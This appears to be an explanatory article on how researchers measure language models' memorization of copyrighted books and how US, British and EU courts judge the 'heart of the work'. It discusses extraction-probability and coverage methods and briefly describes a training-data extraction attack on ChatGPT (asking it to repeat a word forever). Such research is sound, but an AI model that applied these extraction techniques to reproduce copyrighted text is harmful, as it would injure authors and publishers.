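# Measuring Whether Language Models Reproduce the Central Parts of the Texts They Were Trained On

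## What do "heart of the work" and "memorization" mean?

Developers build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by processing enormous collections of text, much of it under copyright. The models retain some of this text, which computer scientists call memorization, and sometimes output long stretches of it word for word. Computer scientists have developed ways to measure how much text a model has memorized. Copyright lawyers in the United States consider both how much was copied and which part. Copying even a short passage can weigh heavily against the copier if the passage belongs to the "heart of the work", meaning the part that matters most in quality.

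The two approaches can give different results. Suppose two models were trained on the same 90,000-word novel. One reproduces 5% of the book, about 4,500 words, all from connecting passages in which people cross a town, order dinner and wait for a train. The other reproduces 0.2%, about 180 words, but they are the scene in which the narrator confesses to the murder. A researcher who counts recovered text will score the first model as 25 times worse. The novelist may well mind the second one more, and a judge might agree.

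### How a model produces text

A language model consists mainly of weights, a very large collection of numbers that are set during training. The developer feeds in text, has the model predict each next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Tokens are words or fragments of words. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, estimates that a token of English is about three-quarters of a word, so 100 tokens are roughly 75 words, and the 180-word confession is about 240 tokens.

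After training, the weights stay fixed unless someone trains the model further. Given a prompt, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from Lemley and Cooper (2026), *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, the prompt is "The dog barked at the", and "cat" may receive a higher probability than "chair" or "moon". A separate rule, the decoding procedure, then selects one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

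Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same output each time, barring small differences in hardware and settings. Sampling picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the output varies between runs. Lowering a setting called temperature makes likely tokens even more likely to be picked, while raising it makes the probabilities more even.

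The choice of decoding rule strongly affects how often a model copies text. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes a hypothetical model, trained on many fairy tales, that gives "time" a 95% chance of following "once upon a". It leaves a small chance for "midnight", since Poe's "The Raven" may also have been in the data. If each of the next 50 tokens in a passage had the same 95% chance, greedy decoding would reproduce the passage on every run, while sampling would reproduce it exactly in only about 8 runs out of 100 (0.95 to the 50th power is roughly 0.077). Researchers call this 0.077 the extraction probability. The weights are identical in both cases, so a low extraction probability under sampling doesn't mean that the model has retained little of the passage.

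### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

For most prompts, a model spreads probability over many plausible continuations. When it has memorized a text, one continuation is far more probable than the rest. Lemley and Cooper, a law professor and a computer scientist, describe an experiment with Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download. Cooper's research team gave it a short snippet from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and it generated a near-exact copy of the whole 304-page book, with a 99.2% match on simple measures of textual similarity. English grammar can't explain this, since many sentences could begin with "Mr. and Mrs. Dursley".

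They then tried the same procedure on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Llama's training data. Prompts of various lengths produced nothing close to Kadrey's text, although one output mentioned characters the prompt had not named. So a model can hold nearly all of one book and show no detectable trace of another book's wording. "Memorization" is a technical term here, and Lemley and Cooper think it is an unfortunate one because it brings to mind a student cramming for an exam.

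Cooper and Grimmelmann distinguish memorization from extraction and regurgitation, two words that people often use as synonyms for it. In extraction, a user intentionally gets a model to output a near-exact copy of something in its training data. Regurgitation covers any such output, whether or not the user intended it. Memorization is a property of the weights, and it exists even if nobody ever prompts for the text. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to Google Books, which scanned complete pages but shows searchers only snippets of an eighth of a page, and permanently withholds one snippet on each page and one full page in ten. The withheld pages are still in the database. Likewise, a chatbot's weights may contain copyrighted passages that a filter keeps out of its output.

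Litigants dispute this distinction. When *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it presented outputs that closely followed its articles for hundreds of words. OpenAI replied that the prompts were adversarial and unlike normal use. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the newspaper's argument by saying that if you measure a toothpick finely enough and translate the number into English, you can "find" that day's *Times* in it. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that all the information in the toothpick case comes from the person doing the measuring, whereas ChatGPT produced text from the article that was not in the prompt.

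They also give an example of a bad test. They asked ChatGPT to repeat the opening monologue of a *Star Trek* series, and it did. But it did equally well with a parody about spices and a diner, which they had written for the test and which was almost certainly not in its training data. Repeating a text on request is therefore no evidence of memorization. Extraction is evidence because it works for some texts and fails for others.

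Adi Haviv and colleagues argue that extracting text from a model depends too much on prompts and prior knowledge to show what the weights contain, and they compare it to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan. Lemley and Cooper reply that a brain scan needs a separate system to draw the picture, while in extraction the model under study generates the text itself. Their reply is strongest when a short prompt produces a long output, as with *Harry Potter*.

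A failed extraction proves much less than a successful one. OpenAI had claimed that its training methods kept its ChatGPT models from memorizing. In late 2023, a team led by Google DeepMind researchers got ChatGPT 3.5 to output training text with a new technique, asking it to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. By the team's measurements, the model had memorized more than any other they tested. Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that the text was already in the model before anyone found this way to extract it.

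Their definition of memorization has four parts, and a model has memorized a text only if all four hold:

1. Someone can reconstruct the text from the model, by any method, including methods that nobody has discovered yet.
2. The result is a near-exact copy. A retelling of the plot in new words doesn't count.
3. The copy covers "a substantial portion" of the original.
4. The original is one specific piece of training data, as opposed to a pattern that the model has generalized from many pieces.

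The third part of this technical definition depends on a legal term, "substantial", and gives no number for it. If "substantial" refers to quantity, there is some case that the model that reproduced 4,500 dull words memorized the novel, and almost none that the model that reproduced the confession did. If it refers to quality, reproducing the confession may be enough. Anyone who measures memorization has to choose one of these readings, and a researcher who sets a minimum length has chosen quantity, perhaps without noticing.

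A second gap is that "a substantial portion" could be measured against a training example or against the whole work, and a developer may split a long work across many examples. The confession is 12% of a 1,500-word piece but 0.2% of the whole novel. Cooper and Grimmelmann mention 50 tokens, which is under 40 words, as an example of a fragment that might be too small for copyright to protect. Often it will be, but 40 words is enough for the last sentence of most novels.

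### Where US law asks how much someone took

American courts consider how much of a work was copied at two points in a case. They look at it under substantial similarity when deciding whether there was infringement, and again under the third factor of fair use when deciding whether to excuse it.

To prove substantial similarity, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant took enough protected expression, though the copying need not be exact. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, combines an objective comparison with the response of an ordinary observer. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, asked in a 1946 music case whether the defendant had taken "so much of what is pleasing to the ears of lay listeners", which considers both the amount taken and its appeal. Neither court's test sets a percentage. According to Lemley and Cooper, copying even a small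 part can infringe if that part contains more than a trivial amount of protectable expression.

Word counts are a poor guide to what copyright protects, as two rulings that Cooper and Grimmelmann compare show. In 1982 a federal court in Texas held that "E.T. Phone home!" on a mug was enough by itself to infringe the copyright in the film. Ten years earlier an appeals court had held that copyright did not protect the phrase "most personal sort of deodorant". The protected phrase has three words and the unprotected one has five, so any minimum length that covered the first would also cover the second.

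Fair use is a defence. It permits some copying that would otherwise infringe, and judges weigh four statutory factors together to decide whether it applies. GovInfo, the US government's publishing service, carries the text of section 107 of the Copyright Act, where Congress listed them:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for nonprofit education;
- the nature of the copyrighted work;
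- the "amount and substantiality of the portion used", set against the whole work;
- the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

The "heart of the work" belongs to the third fair use factor, which considers the "amount and substantiality" of what was copied. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court read that factor to cover quality as well as length. The statute compares the copied portion with the work as a whole, not with the part a developer used for training, which settles the denominator that the technical definition leaves open. Quality mostly helps the plaintiff. It can make copying 180 words serious, but a dull passage of 4,500 words still counts at its full length.

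### Copies in training, in the weights and in outputs

A language model can involve copying at three stages, and the importance of a passage matters more at some of them than at others.

Jones Day's *US Copyright Office Issues Guidance on Generative AI Training* (2025) summarizes the copying steps that the Office described in a May 2025 report. To train a model, developers download works, convert them, transfer the dataset to fast storage and copy it temporarily in batches during training. These copies can include the entire work, which necessarily includes its heart. Lemley and Cooper, writing in mid-2026, report that US courts have so far treated the training of models as fair use, though only district courts have ruled.

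Whether a model's weights are themselves copies of its training works is a harder question. The Copyright Office report says they may contain such copies, in a passage reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *US Copyright Issues Pre Publication Version of 3rd Report on AI Training* (2025). If they do, anyone who later copies the weights could infringe, even someone who had no part in the training. According to Perkins Coie's *Copyright Office Stakes Out Position*, the Office reasons that if a model can output a work that nobody supplied in the prompt, the work must exist in some form in the weights. Cooper and Grimmelmann argue similarly. Liability then depends on whether the model has retained "substantial protectable expression", a phrase from the report that Sidley's *Generative AI Meets Copyright Scrutiny* highlights. The technical definition also uses the word "substantial", and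 neither gives a numerical threshold for it.

Courts disagree on whether a model's weights can be a copy of a work. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's model contained copies of song lyrics, a ruling now under appeal. An English court reached the opposite result that month for the image generator Stable Diffusion, on different evidence. US courts had not decided the point when Lemley and Cooper wrote. Lemley and Cooper expect a functional answer, under which a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract it with relatively little effort. They add that if partial extraction makes a model a copy, it is a copy of the parts that come out. On that view, a model that readily produced the confession and nothing else would contain a copy of the confession, and courts would then have to decide whether 180 words of that kind are enough.

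The question arises most directly with outputs, because anyone can compare the text with the novel and see whether it includes the confession. Each output that is substantially similar to a work is another copy, separate from whatever the weights hold. The developer's choices after training also affect outputs. For example, a filter can prevent a copy of the confession from appearing on a user's screen, but it doesn't change the weights.

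## How do courts decide which part is the heart?

Copyright law has no formula for finding the heart of a work, so American judges decide case by case, using evidence such as an editor's reasons for choosing a passage or the price a magazine agreed to pay for it. In an 1841 dispute over George Washington's letters, Justice Joseph Story told courts to look at "the quantity and value of the materials used". The modern version of this approach comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), a dispute over Gerald Ford's memoir.

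### The Ford memoir

Gerald Ford signed a contract to write his memoirs in 1977, shortly after leaving the White House. The contract also gave his publishers, Harper & Row and Reader's Digest, the right to sell excerpts before the book came out. Two years later, with the manuscript nearly finished, they sold *Time* magazine the exclusive right to print 7,500 words of Ford's account of why he had pardoned Richard Nixon. *Time* agreed to pay $25,000, half in advance and half on publication.

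Two or three weeks before *Time*'s article was due, an unidentified person brought the manuscript to Victor Navasky, the editor of *The Nation*, a political magazine. Navasky knew he had no permission to use it and had to return it quickly. He wrote a 2,250-word article from it, adding no research or commentary of his own, and published the article on April 3, 1979. *Time* dropped its piece and refused to pay the remaining $12,500.

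Much of the article retold facts from the manuscript, and copyright doesn't cover facts, so the case was about Ford's own wording. *The Nation* admitted copying between 300 and 400 of his words, and 300 words is 0.15% of the roughly 200,000-word manuscript. The trial judge still found that the magazine had taken "essentially the heart of the book". The Second Circuit reversed, calling the amount taken "infinitesimal". The Supreme Court then reversed the Second Circuit by six votes to three.

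Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the majority, did not compare the copied sentences with the rest of the book. She relied on what people in the publishing trade had said and done:

- An editor at *Time* had found the pardon chapters more "interesting and moving" than anything else Ford had written in the book.
- Navasky had picked the quotations as among the most powerful passages in those chapters. He testified that a summary could not convey Ford's "absolute certainty" or the "definitive quality" of the original, or show readers that the words came from Ford himself.
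- The quotations made up at least 13% of the article, and O'Connor thought Navasky had built the piece around them.
- *Time* had paid for an excerpt on the same subject. It could renegotiate the second payment if anything from chapters 1 and 3 appeared elsewhere first, so the parties had marked out the valuable chapters before any dispute began.

O'Connor discussed the *Time* contract under the fourth fair use factor, market harm. In 1994, the Court made commercial value part of the meaning of "heart" when it described the Ford quotations from the earlier case as the part most likely to be newsworthy and to matter in selling excerpts.

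The *Time* editor's remark and the contract both concern whole chapters. Only Navasky's testimony and the layout of his article bear on the sentences he copied. Some of those sentences are strong. Describing his visit to Nixon in hospital, Ford writes, "I thought I had never seen anyone closer to death." But the appendix in which the Court marked the copied text also includes Ford asking Henry Kissinger to stay in office, and Ford's opinion that "massive airstrikes" on Cambodia would be overkill. Neither passage is about the pardon, and the majority didn't consider whether they were part of the heart.

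If copied passages make up a large share of the article, that counts against the copier, because it suggests that he, too, thought them valuable. But a small share doesn't help him. O'Connor quoted the judge Learned Hand, who had written in 1936 that a plagiarist cannot excuse himself by showing how much of his work he did not copy.

Several other facts helped the publishers. The memoir was unpublished, and the majority held that an author's right to control the first appearance of a work ordinarily outweighs a claim of fair use. Navasky had used a manuscript he knew he was not supposed to have, and *Time*'s cancellation was unusually clear proof of lost money. O'Connor accepted that even substantial quotations might be fair in a review of a published book. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that quoting 300 words from the heart of a book is always too much.

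### Brennan's objection

Justice William Brennan, writing for the three dissenters, argued that the majority had used the trial judge's phrase "heart of the book" without checking what the judge had meant by it. The judge had applied it to the "totality" of facts, documents and reflections in the memoir, most of which was information *The Nation* was free to print. Brennan accepted that this information may well have held most of the manuscript's value, but wrote that taking the heart in that sense is irrelevant to copyright.

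One of his examples concerns Ronald Reagan. Ford spent several hundred words on his dealings with Reagan before the 1976 Republican convention. *The Nation* condensed them into one sentence, which said that Ford might have chosen Reagan as his running mate but for a misunderstanding. Some readers may have found that sentence the most interesting in the article, but Harper & Row had no claim to it.

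Brennan then sorted the words that *The Nation* had quoted. Many were matter-of-fact reports of conversations and contained little expression. He picked out six quotations, about 240 words in all, in which Ford reflected on events or gave his impressions of Nixon, and he agreed with the majority that these were writing of substantial quality. All nine justices therefore accepted that this 0.12% or so of the manuscript mattered, but they disagreed over whether a news report could use it. Brennan pointed out that a critic reviewing the book could have quoted the same six passages with little risk. He concluded that the majority was objecting to when *The Nation* published, which he thought belonged under market harm.

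His objection applies to anyone who asks readers to mark the central passages of a book. Readers of a memoir may mark its biggest revelations, and many of those will be facts that anyone is free to repeat in other words. This distinction is harder to draw in fiction, because the novelist invents the facts. Still, in the murder novel imagined earlier, copyright would not protect the bare idea that the narrator is the killer, though it may well protect the 180 words in which he admits it.

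### When a copier may take the heart

Nine years after the Ford case, the Supreme Court considered a copier who had a good reason to take the most memorable part of a work. The rap group 2 Live Crew had asked for permission to parody Roy Orbison's 1964 song "Oh, Pretty Woman", offering credit and a fee. The publisher refused, but the group released its version anyway and had sold nearly a quarter of a million copies when the publisher sued almost a year later. An appeals court ruled against the group, partly because it had taken the heart of the original and made it the heart of a new work.

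The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reasoning in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music, Inc.* (1994). The group had copied Orbison's first line and his opening bass riff. Justice David Souter wrote that if these were the heart of the song, they were also the parts that most readily brought it to mind, and a parody fails if the audience can't tell what it is mocking. Listeners would not have recognized the target from a less memorable part. Under the third factor, courts therefore consider whether the amount and importance of the copied material are reasonable for the purpose of the copying.

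Souter wrote that once a parody has taken enough for listeners to recognize the original, how much more it may take depends on how far the new work is a parody and how likely it is to replace the original in the market. He then considered what else the group had done besides taking the heart. After the first line, the lyrics departed sharply from Orbison's, and the group had added scraper noises, solos in other keys and a different drum beat. The Court found that the group had not taken too much of the lyrics, but it left open whether repeating the riff was excessive and sent that question back to the lower courts.

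To find the heart in *Campbell*, Souter looked at which features an audience would recognize, whereas the evidence in the Ford case was about emotional power and market price. A work's most recognizable line is often not its most moving or most valuable one, so an expert told only to find "the heart" could reasonably pick any of the three.

A copier's purpose can also justify taking a large part of a work. The U.S. Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Google LLC v. Oracle America, Inc.* concerned the Java programming platform, which includes a library of ready-made tasks that programmers call up by name. Google wanted programmers who knew Java to be able to write software for Android phones, so it copied about 11,500 lines of "declaring code", which names and organizes the tasks. It wrote its own code to carry them out.

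Those lines were nearly all the declaring code for hundreds of tasks, but only 0.4% of the 2.86 million lines in the whole library. A commentator on SCOTUSblog, which covers the Court, called this largely a "baseline problem". The majority, in an opinion by Justice Stephen Breyer, compared the lines with the whole library, because the declaring code existed only to call up the rest and because Google had copied it for a legitimate purpose. The share was more than two and a half times the share in the Ford case, yet this time the third factor favoured Google.

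The U.S. Supreme Court explained the difference partly by why the copier wanted the material. Google took the lines because programmers had already learned them, not for their creativity or beauty, whereas Navasky chose Ford's sentences for their wording. According to Breyer, a small excerpt can be too much if it is the heart of the work's creative expression, while a larger one can be fair if it captures little of that expression or is central to a valid purpose. An appeals court had thought Google needed only 170 lines to make Java usable on its phones. Breyer replied that this view of Google's aim was too narrow, because Google wanted to let programmers use what they already knew.

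Breyer illustrated the baseline problem with a one-sentence story by Augusto Monterroso: "When he awoke, the dinosaur was still there." Copying that sentence takes the entire work, although copying a sentence of the same length from a novel may be trivial. The same problem arises when researchers test models on anthologies, story collections or newspaper archives. If they treat each file as one work, they may count a fully reproduced poem as a tiny fragment of the file.

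Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, cited evidence much like *Time*'s cancelled article. Before Android, device makers paid to install Java. Right after Android's release, Samsung's contract with Oracle fell from $40 million to about $1 million, and Amazon used Android to negotiate a 97.5% discount. If the heart of a work is the part that buyers pay for, these figures suggest that the declaring code was close to it. The majority gave more weight to creative expression than to commercial value. The Court did not have to choose between them in the Ford case, because the same passages were both expressive and commercially valuable.

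### What reaches the reader

In *Authors Guild v. Google, Inc* (2015), the Second Circuit considered Google's scanning of more than 20 million books for a search tool that showed users only snippets. Judge Pierre Leval accepted that the tool needed the full text, since otherwise it could not reliably tell users whether a word appears in a book. He judged the snippets by how much of a book they made available to people who might otherwise buy it. Leval linked the third factor to the fourth because the more someone copies, or the more important the part, the more likely the copy is to replace the book.

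He then examined how the limits on what Google displayed worked together. Google permanently withheld some snippets and pages, and it showed at most three snippets for each search term, with no more than one from any page. Repeating the search, even from different computers, brought up the same three. Google turned snippets off entirely for dictionaries, cookbooks and books of short poems, where a single snippet, which is long enough to hold all of Monterroso's story, might be all the reader wants.

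The plaintiffs hired researchers to get as much text as they could. After weeks of searching with different words, the researchers recovered less than 16% of any book, mostly in scattered pieces. Leval thought even this figure overstated the threat, because a reader needs text in order. Google also cut its snippets by lines on the page, regardless of where a sentence or an argument ended, so a user could not easily assemble a continuous discussion.

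Those limits would give the murder novel's confession some protection, though by accident. At 24 lines to a page, its 180 words would fill roughly five snippets. A search would show at most one of them from any page, and one of the five might be permanently unavailable. Someone who knew the scene could still recover most of the confession by searching for different words from it. Nobody in the case recorded whether the 16% included anything central, and none of Google's rules depended on a passage's importance, apart from the exclusion of certain kinds of books.

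The Second Circuit also did not require Google to prevent all harm. The U.S. Copyright Office notes in its summary of the ruling that the judges expected "some loss of sales". They thought the snippets too "cumbersome, disjointed, and incomplete" to replace a book.

### The British and European rules

British courts consider quality at an earlier stage, when deciding whether there is infringement and before considering any defence. Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, someone who copies less than a whole work infringes only by taking a "substantial part" of it. In *Ladbroke v William Hill* (1964), a case about football betting coupons, Lord Reid said that whether a part is substantial depends "much more on the quality than on the quantity" of what the copier took. Thirty years earlier, the Court of Appeal had found that a newsreel infringed the copyright in the march "Colonel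 Bogey" by including about 20 seconds of it, which contained the main tune.

British courts also differ from O'Connor on whether the copier's own work matters. In *Designers Guild v Russell Williams* (2000), a dispute over fabric designs, the House of Lords held that a part must be substantial in relation to the work it came from, and that its importance in the copier's work does not count. Under this approach, Navasky's quotations would have been just as much an infringement in a 500-page book.

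The Court of Justice of the European Union set out a different test in *Infopaq* (2009). Infopaq, a Danish company, sold summaries of press coverage. Its software scanned newspaper articles, searched them for words its clients had chosen, and stored each match with the five words on either side as an 11-word extract. The judges held that storing and printing such an extract can be a partial reproduction if the extract expresses the author's own intellectual creation. They left it to the Danish courts to apply that test to the articles. They said that single words don't qualify, but that an author can show originality through the choice, order and combination of words. They were also concerned that many searches of one article could together reproduce long stretches of it.

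The *Infopaq* test is based on originality, and a passage can be original without being important. Eleven well-chosen words about a train journey might pass, though no reader would call them the heart of the novel. This lowers the threshold for infringement and makes the confession less special. British courts adopted the *Infopaq* approach while the United Kingdom was an EU member, and have since had to consider both quality and originality when interpreting "substantial part". An American audit that scored only central passages would therefore miss much of what could infringe in Europe.

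### What a measurement would have to capture

American courts look at five things that a count of recovered words does not fully capture. Only the first two describe the copied text itself.

| What courts look at | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the words are protected expression | Ford's description of Nixon in hospital, as opposed to the fact that Ford visited him | The text |
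| Importance within the source | The pardon chapters that *Time* paid to excerpt | The text, and how readers and buyers value it |
| Importance within the copying work | The quotations that made up 13% of *The Nation*'s article | The use |
| Purpose of the copying | A parodist's need for a line that listeners will recognize | The use |
| How much reaches the public | Scattered snippets from less than 16% of a book | The use |

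Someone could assess the first two once for each novel and apply the results to every model trained on it. A lawyer or scholar could separate expression from facts, and readers could rate the importance of each passage. The importance ratings would be the less stable of the two. *Time* paid for exclusivity, so the price of its 7,500 words would have dropped once they were published, even though the sentences stayed the same. Each importance rating should therefore include the date, who gave it, and what they were asked to judge.

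The other three, such as importance within the copying work, can change from one output to the next. If a chatbot answers a question with the 180-word confession and 20 words of introduction, the confession is 90% of the answer. In a 3,000-word essay on unreliable narrators, it is 6%. It would be a tiny share of everything the model could ever write, but Learned Hand's remark suggests that a developer would gain little from pointing this out.

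Purpose is even harder to judge when a model reproduces a passage, because nobody may have chosen it. Navasky's testimony was some of the best evidence in the Ford case because he had read the manuscript, chosen particular sentences and could explain why. With a model, a court would have to look at what the user asked for and why the developer built and trained the system as it did. A student who wants to analyse the confession and a reader who wants the ending without buying the book could receive the same 180 words, but the student would have the better claim to fair use.

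Researchers can measure how much of a text reaches the public if they test the product people use, with its filters on. The weeks of searching in the Google Books case were an early test of this kind, in which people tried hard to extract text. Leval considered the percentage they recovered, the order of the pieces, the gaps between them and the effort involved. A test of a chatbot would need to record the same details, and also whether the recovered text included the most important passages, which the researchers in that case had no reason to record.

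## How do researchers measure how much of a book a model has memorized?

The researchers in the Google Books case had to piece books together from what a search page showed them. People who study language models can often examine the model itself. Meta and some other developers release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download, and a researcher who runs one can see the probability it assigns to every token of a book. Much of the published work on whole books comes from one group around A. Feder Cooper, the computer scientist who also wrote with Grimmelmann and with Lemley.

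### The yes-or-no test

The standard test is called discoverable extraction:

1. Take 100 consecutive tokens of text from the training data.
2. Split them into a prefix of 50 tokens and a suffix of 50.
3. Give the model the prefix and have it generate 50 tokens by greedy decoding.
4. Count a success if all 50 match the suffix exactly.

The prefix can vary in length. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues write in *How much more extraction risk do we find*, a plain-language guide to these methods, that the field tends to accept an output as evidence of memorization only if it is at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, long. A model may complete a shorter phrase just because it is predictable.

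To get a figure for a whole dataset, researchers draw many sequences at random, run the test on each, and compute the average extraction rate:

$$\text{extraction rate} = \frac{\text{number of sequences whose suffix the model reproduced}}{\text{number of sequences tested}}$$

Developers often publish a rate of this kind when they release a model.

The test takes little compute, but it misses a lot of memorized text. The guide gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*, the passage near the end about Tom and Daisy being careless people. With greedy decoding, Llama 1 13B, one of Meta's earlier models, reproduces the passage except for the last character, an ellipsis instead of Fitzgerald's full stop, so the passage fails the test. But when the same model samples its tokens, as chatbots usually do, it outputs Fitzgerald's exact words about one time in seven.

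A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how likely a model is to reproduce a passage. If a model has a 50% chance of reproducing one passage and a 0.2% chance of reproducing another, a user would need about two attempts on average to see the first and about 500 to see the second.

### Extraction probability

Jamie Hayes and colleagues proposed measuring that chance directly, and Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied the idea to books. For a sequence *z* that ends in a suffix of *k* tokens, the extraction probability is

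$$p_z = \Pr(s_1 \mid \text{prefix}) \times \Pr(s_2 \mid \text{prefix}, s_1) \times \cdots \times \Pr(s_k \mid \text{prefix}, s_1, \ldots, s_{k-1})$$

Here *s_1* to *s_k* are the tokens of the real suffix in order, and each factor is the probability the model assigns to one token given all the text before it. A 50-token suffix gives 50 factors.

The product shrinks quickly as the suffix gets longer. If the model gives every correct token a 90% chance, the chance of getting all 50 is 0.9 to the 50th power, or about 0.5%. For a 100-token suffix, it is about 0.003%. In text the model has not memorized, many of the factors are far below 90%, so even a 1% probability for the whole suffix is remarkably high.

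For the careless-people passage, Llama 1 30B has an extraction probability of about 35% for the 32-token suffix, which works out to an average probability of close to 97% per token. A user who prompted the model with the first half of the passage would need fewer than three attempts, on average, to get the exact second half. With Microsoft's Phi 4, it would take more than 62. The chance of seeing the suffix at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p_z*)ⁿ, so ten attempts with the Llama model would succeed almost 99% of the time.

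Researchers can calculate the number without making those attempts. They give the model the real prefix and suffix together, and a single pass over the 100 tokens returns the probability of each one. The measurement is exact and fast enough to repeat many thousands of times, but it requires the model's token probabilities, which a chatbot's ordinary interface doesn't provide.

Researchers must also choose how high a probability counts as memorization. The books study uses 0.1%. A 50-token suffix reaches that threshold only if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is at least about 87%. For example, a suffix just reaches it if the model is certain of 47 tokens and gives the other three 10% each. When the researchers ran the same test on books published after the models' training, no ordinary passage came close to the threshold.

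Later work suggests that 0.1% is a very strict threshold for memorization. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) compared books from the training data with similar text that the model could not have seen, and found that the threshold for Llama 3.1 70B could be as low as 10⁻²⁷. A passage with that probability may well be memorized, although no one could ever obtain it by sampling. They now use the term "extractable memorization" only for memorized text that is also nearly certain to come out within a realistic number of attempts.

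The significance of a low extraction probability for the third fair use factor depends on how many people use the model. If the probability is 0.1%, one user needs about 1,000 attempts on average to get the exact passage. But if a million users each gave the model the same prefix once, about 1,000 of them would receive it.

### Measuring one whole book

To cover a whole book, Cooper and colleagues slide a 100-token window along the text in overlapping steps. For each window, they compute *p_z* using the first 50 tokens as the prefix and the next 50 as the suffix. One novel from 2025 took about 62,000 windows.

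They then summarize the results as extraction coverage, the share of the book's characters that fall inside at least one suffix whose probability reaches a chosen threshold τ:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{L}\,\Bigl|\bigcup_{z:\,p_z \ge \tau} \text{span}(z)\Bigr|$$

*L* is the length of the book in characters, and span(*z*) is the set of character positions in the suffix of *z*. Because of the union, each character counts only once, even if several suffixes include it. Suppose only two suffixes pass in a text of 10,000 characters, one running from character 1,001 to 1,200 and the other from 1,101 to 1,300. Together they cover 300 characters, so coverage is 3%.

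The latest version of the study applies this to 200 books and 14 open-weight models. The books come from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta used to train its Llama models. The team drew 100 at random and chose the other 100 by hand, including popular titles, obscure titles, and works connected with the plaintiffs in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright suit by authors. Because half the books were hand-picked, the share of heavily memorized books in the sample can't be taken as the share in Books3.

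Ten of the most-studied models in the group are versions of Llama or Pythia, a model family built for research. Their developers trained all ten on Books3.

The other four are Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, and models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google, whose developers have not disclosed whether they used Books3.

Coverage varied enormously. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 0.6% of Books3 sequences on average. At the 0.1% threshold, its coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* was about 96.3%, and it had memorized effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Coverage of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* stayed below 0.4% in every model and at every threshold. Raising the threshold leaves only the text that comes out most easily:

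| Model | Book | Coverage at 1% | Coverage at 10% | Coverage at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

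Larger models generally memorize more, and newer Llama models memorize more than older ones of similar size, but the pattern doesn't hold for every book. At the 50% threshold, the small Pythia model covers more of *Sandman Slim* than Llama 3.1 70B does. Models of similar size from different companies can also differ widely. Llama 3.1 70B covers about 49.1% of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, one of the randomly chosen books, while comparable models from DeepSeek and Alibaba cover about 3.9% and 5.8%.

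These percentages depend partly on the length of the prefix. With 50-token prefixes, Llama 3.1 70B covers about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, including some famous quotations that other models have also memorized. With 800-token prefixes, around 600 words, coverage rises to nearly 80%. A coverage figure is therefore a lower bound on memorization, and it means little without the prefix length.

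Researchers also have to choose what to count as the book. The Books3 file of *1984* has an editor's foreword and an appendix that the model has not memorized, followed by selections from Orwell's other writing that it has. The *Harry Potter* file ends with the first chapter of the second book in the series. If the denominator *L* is the length of the file, it is not quite the length of the work that a court would consider. This is a small version of the baseline problem in the Google and Oracle case.

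### Why an average can't answer an author's question

An average of 0.6% could mean that a model memorized 1,200 of the 200,000 books completely and nothing of the others, or that it memorized 0.6% of every book, which is 540 words of a 90,000-word novel. The actual results are closer to the first case, although many books fall in between. Llama 3.1 70B covers less than 2% of most of the 200 books and more than 10% of many.

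Random sampling also leaves most books out. If researchers drew 10,000 sequences from Books3, at least 190,000 of its books would have no effect on the result. An author who read the published rate would learn almost nothing about her own novel, and the developer could not use it to show that the novel was safe. On their study's website, *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues likewise argue that copyright concerns specific works, so the useful question is how much of a particular book a particular model has memorized.

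Memorization of one book is a poor guide to memorization of the same author's other books. Most of the plaintiffs' books in the sample showed little memorization. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized most of *We Were Eight Years in Power* by Ta-Nehisi Coates, but the results for Coates's other books were different. Cooper and colleagues conclude that class actions are poorly suited to claims about memorization, because someone would have to test each book.

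That conclusion would help defendants, and one of the study's authors, Lemley, used to represent them. He and Cooper disclose that he formerly represented defendants in AI copyright suits, including *Kadrey v. Meta*, and had no clients as of July 2026. Cooper was a full-time Microsoft employee until December 2025. Still, the study's most striking result is bad for Meta. Others can check the measurements because the team has published its code and its results for each book, but the study's legal conclusions are more open to dispute.

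### From scattered pieces to a whole book

High coverage doesn't mean that a person could extract the book from the model. Each measurement starts from 50 real tokens, so someone copying a book with this method would already need at least half of it. They might also need 1,000 attempts for some passages, with no way of telling which output was correct. Cooper and colleagues say nobody would realistically copy a book this way.

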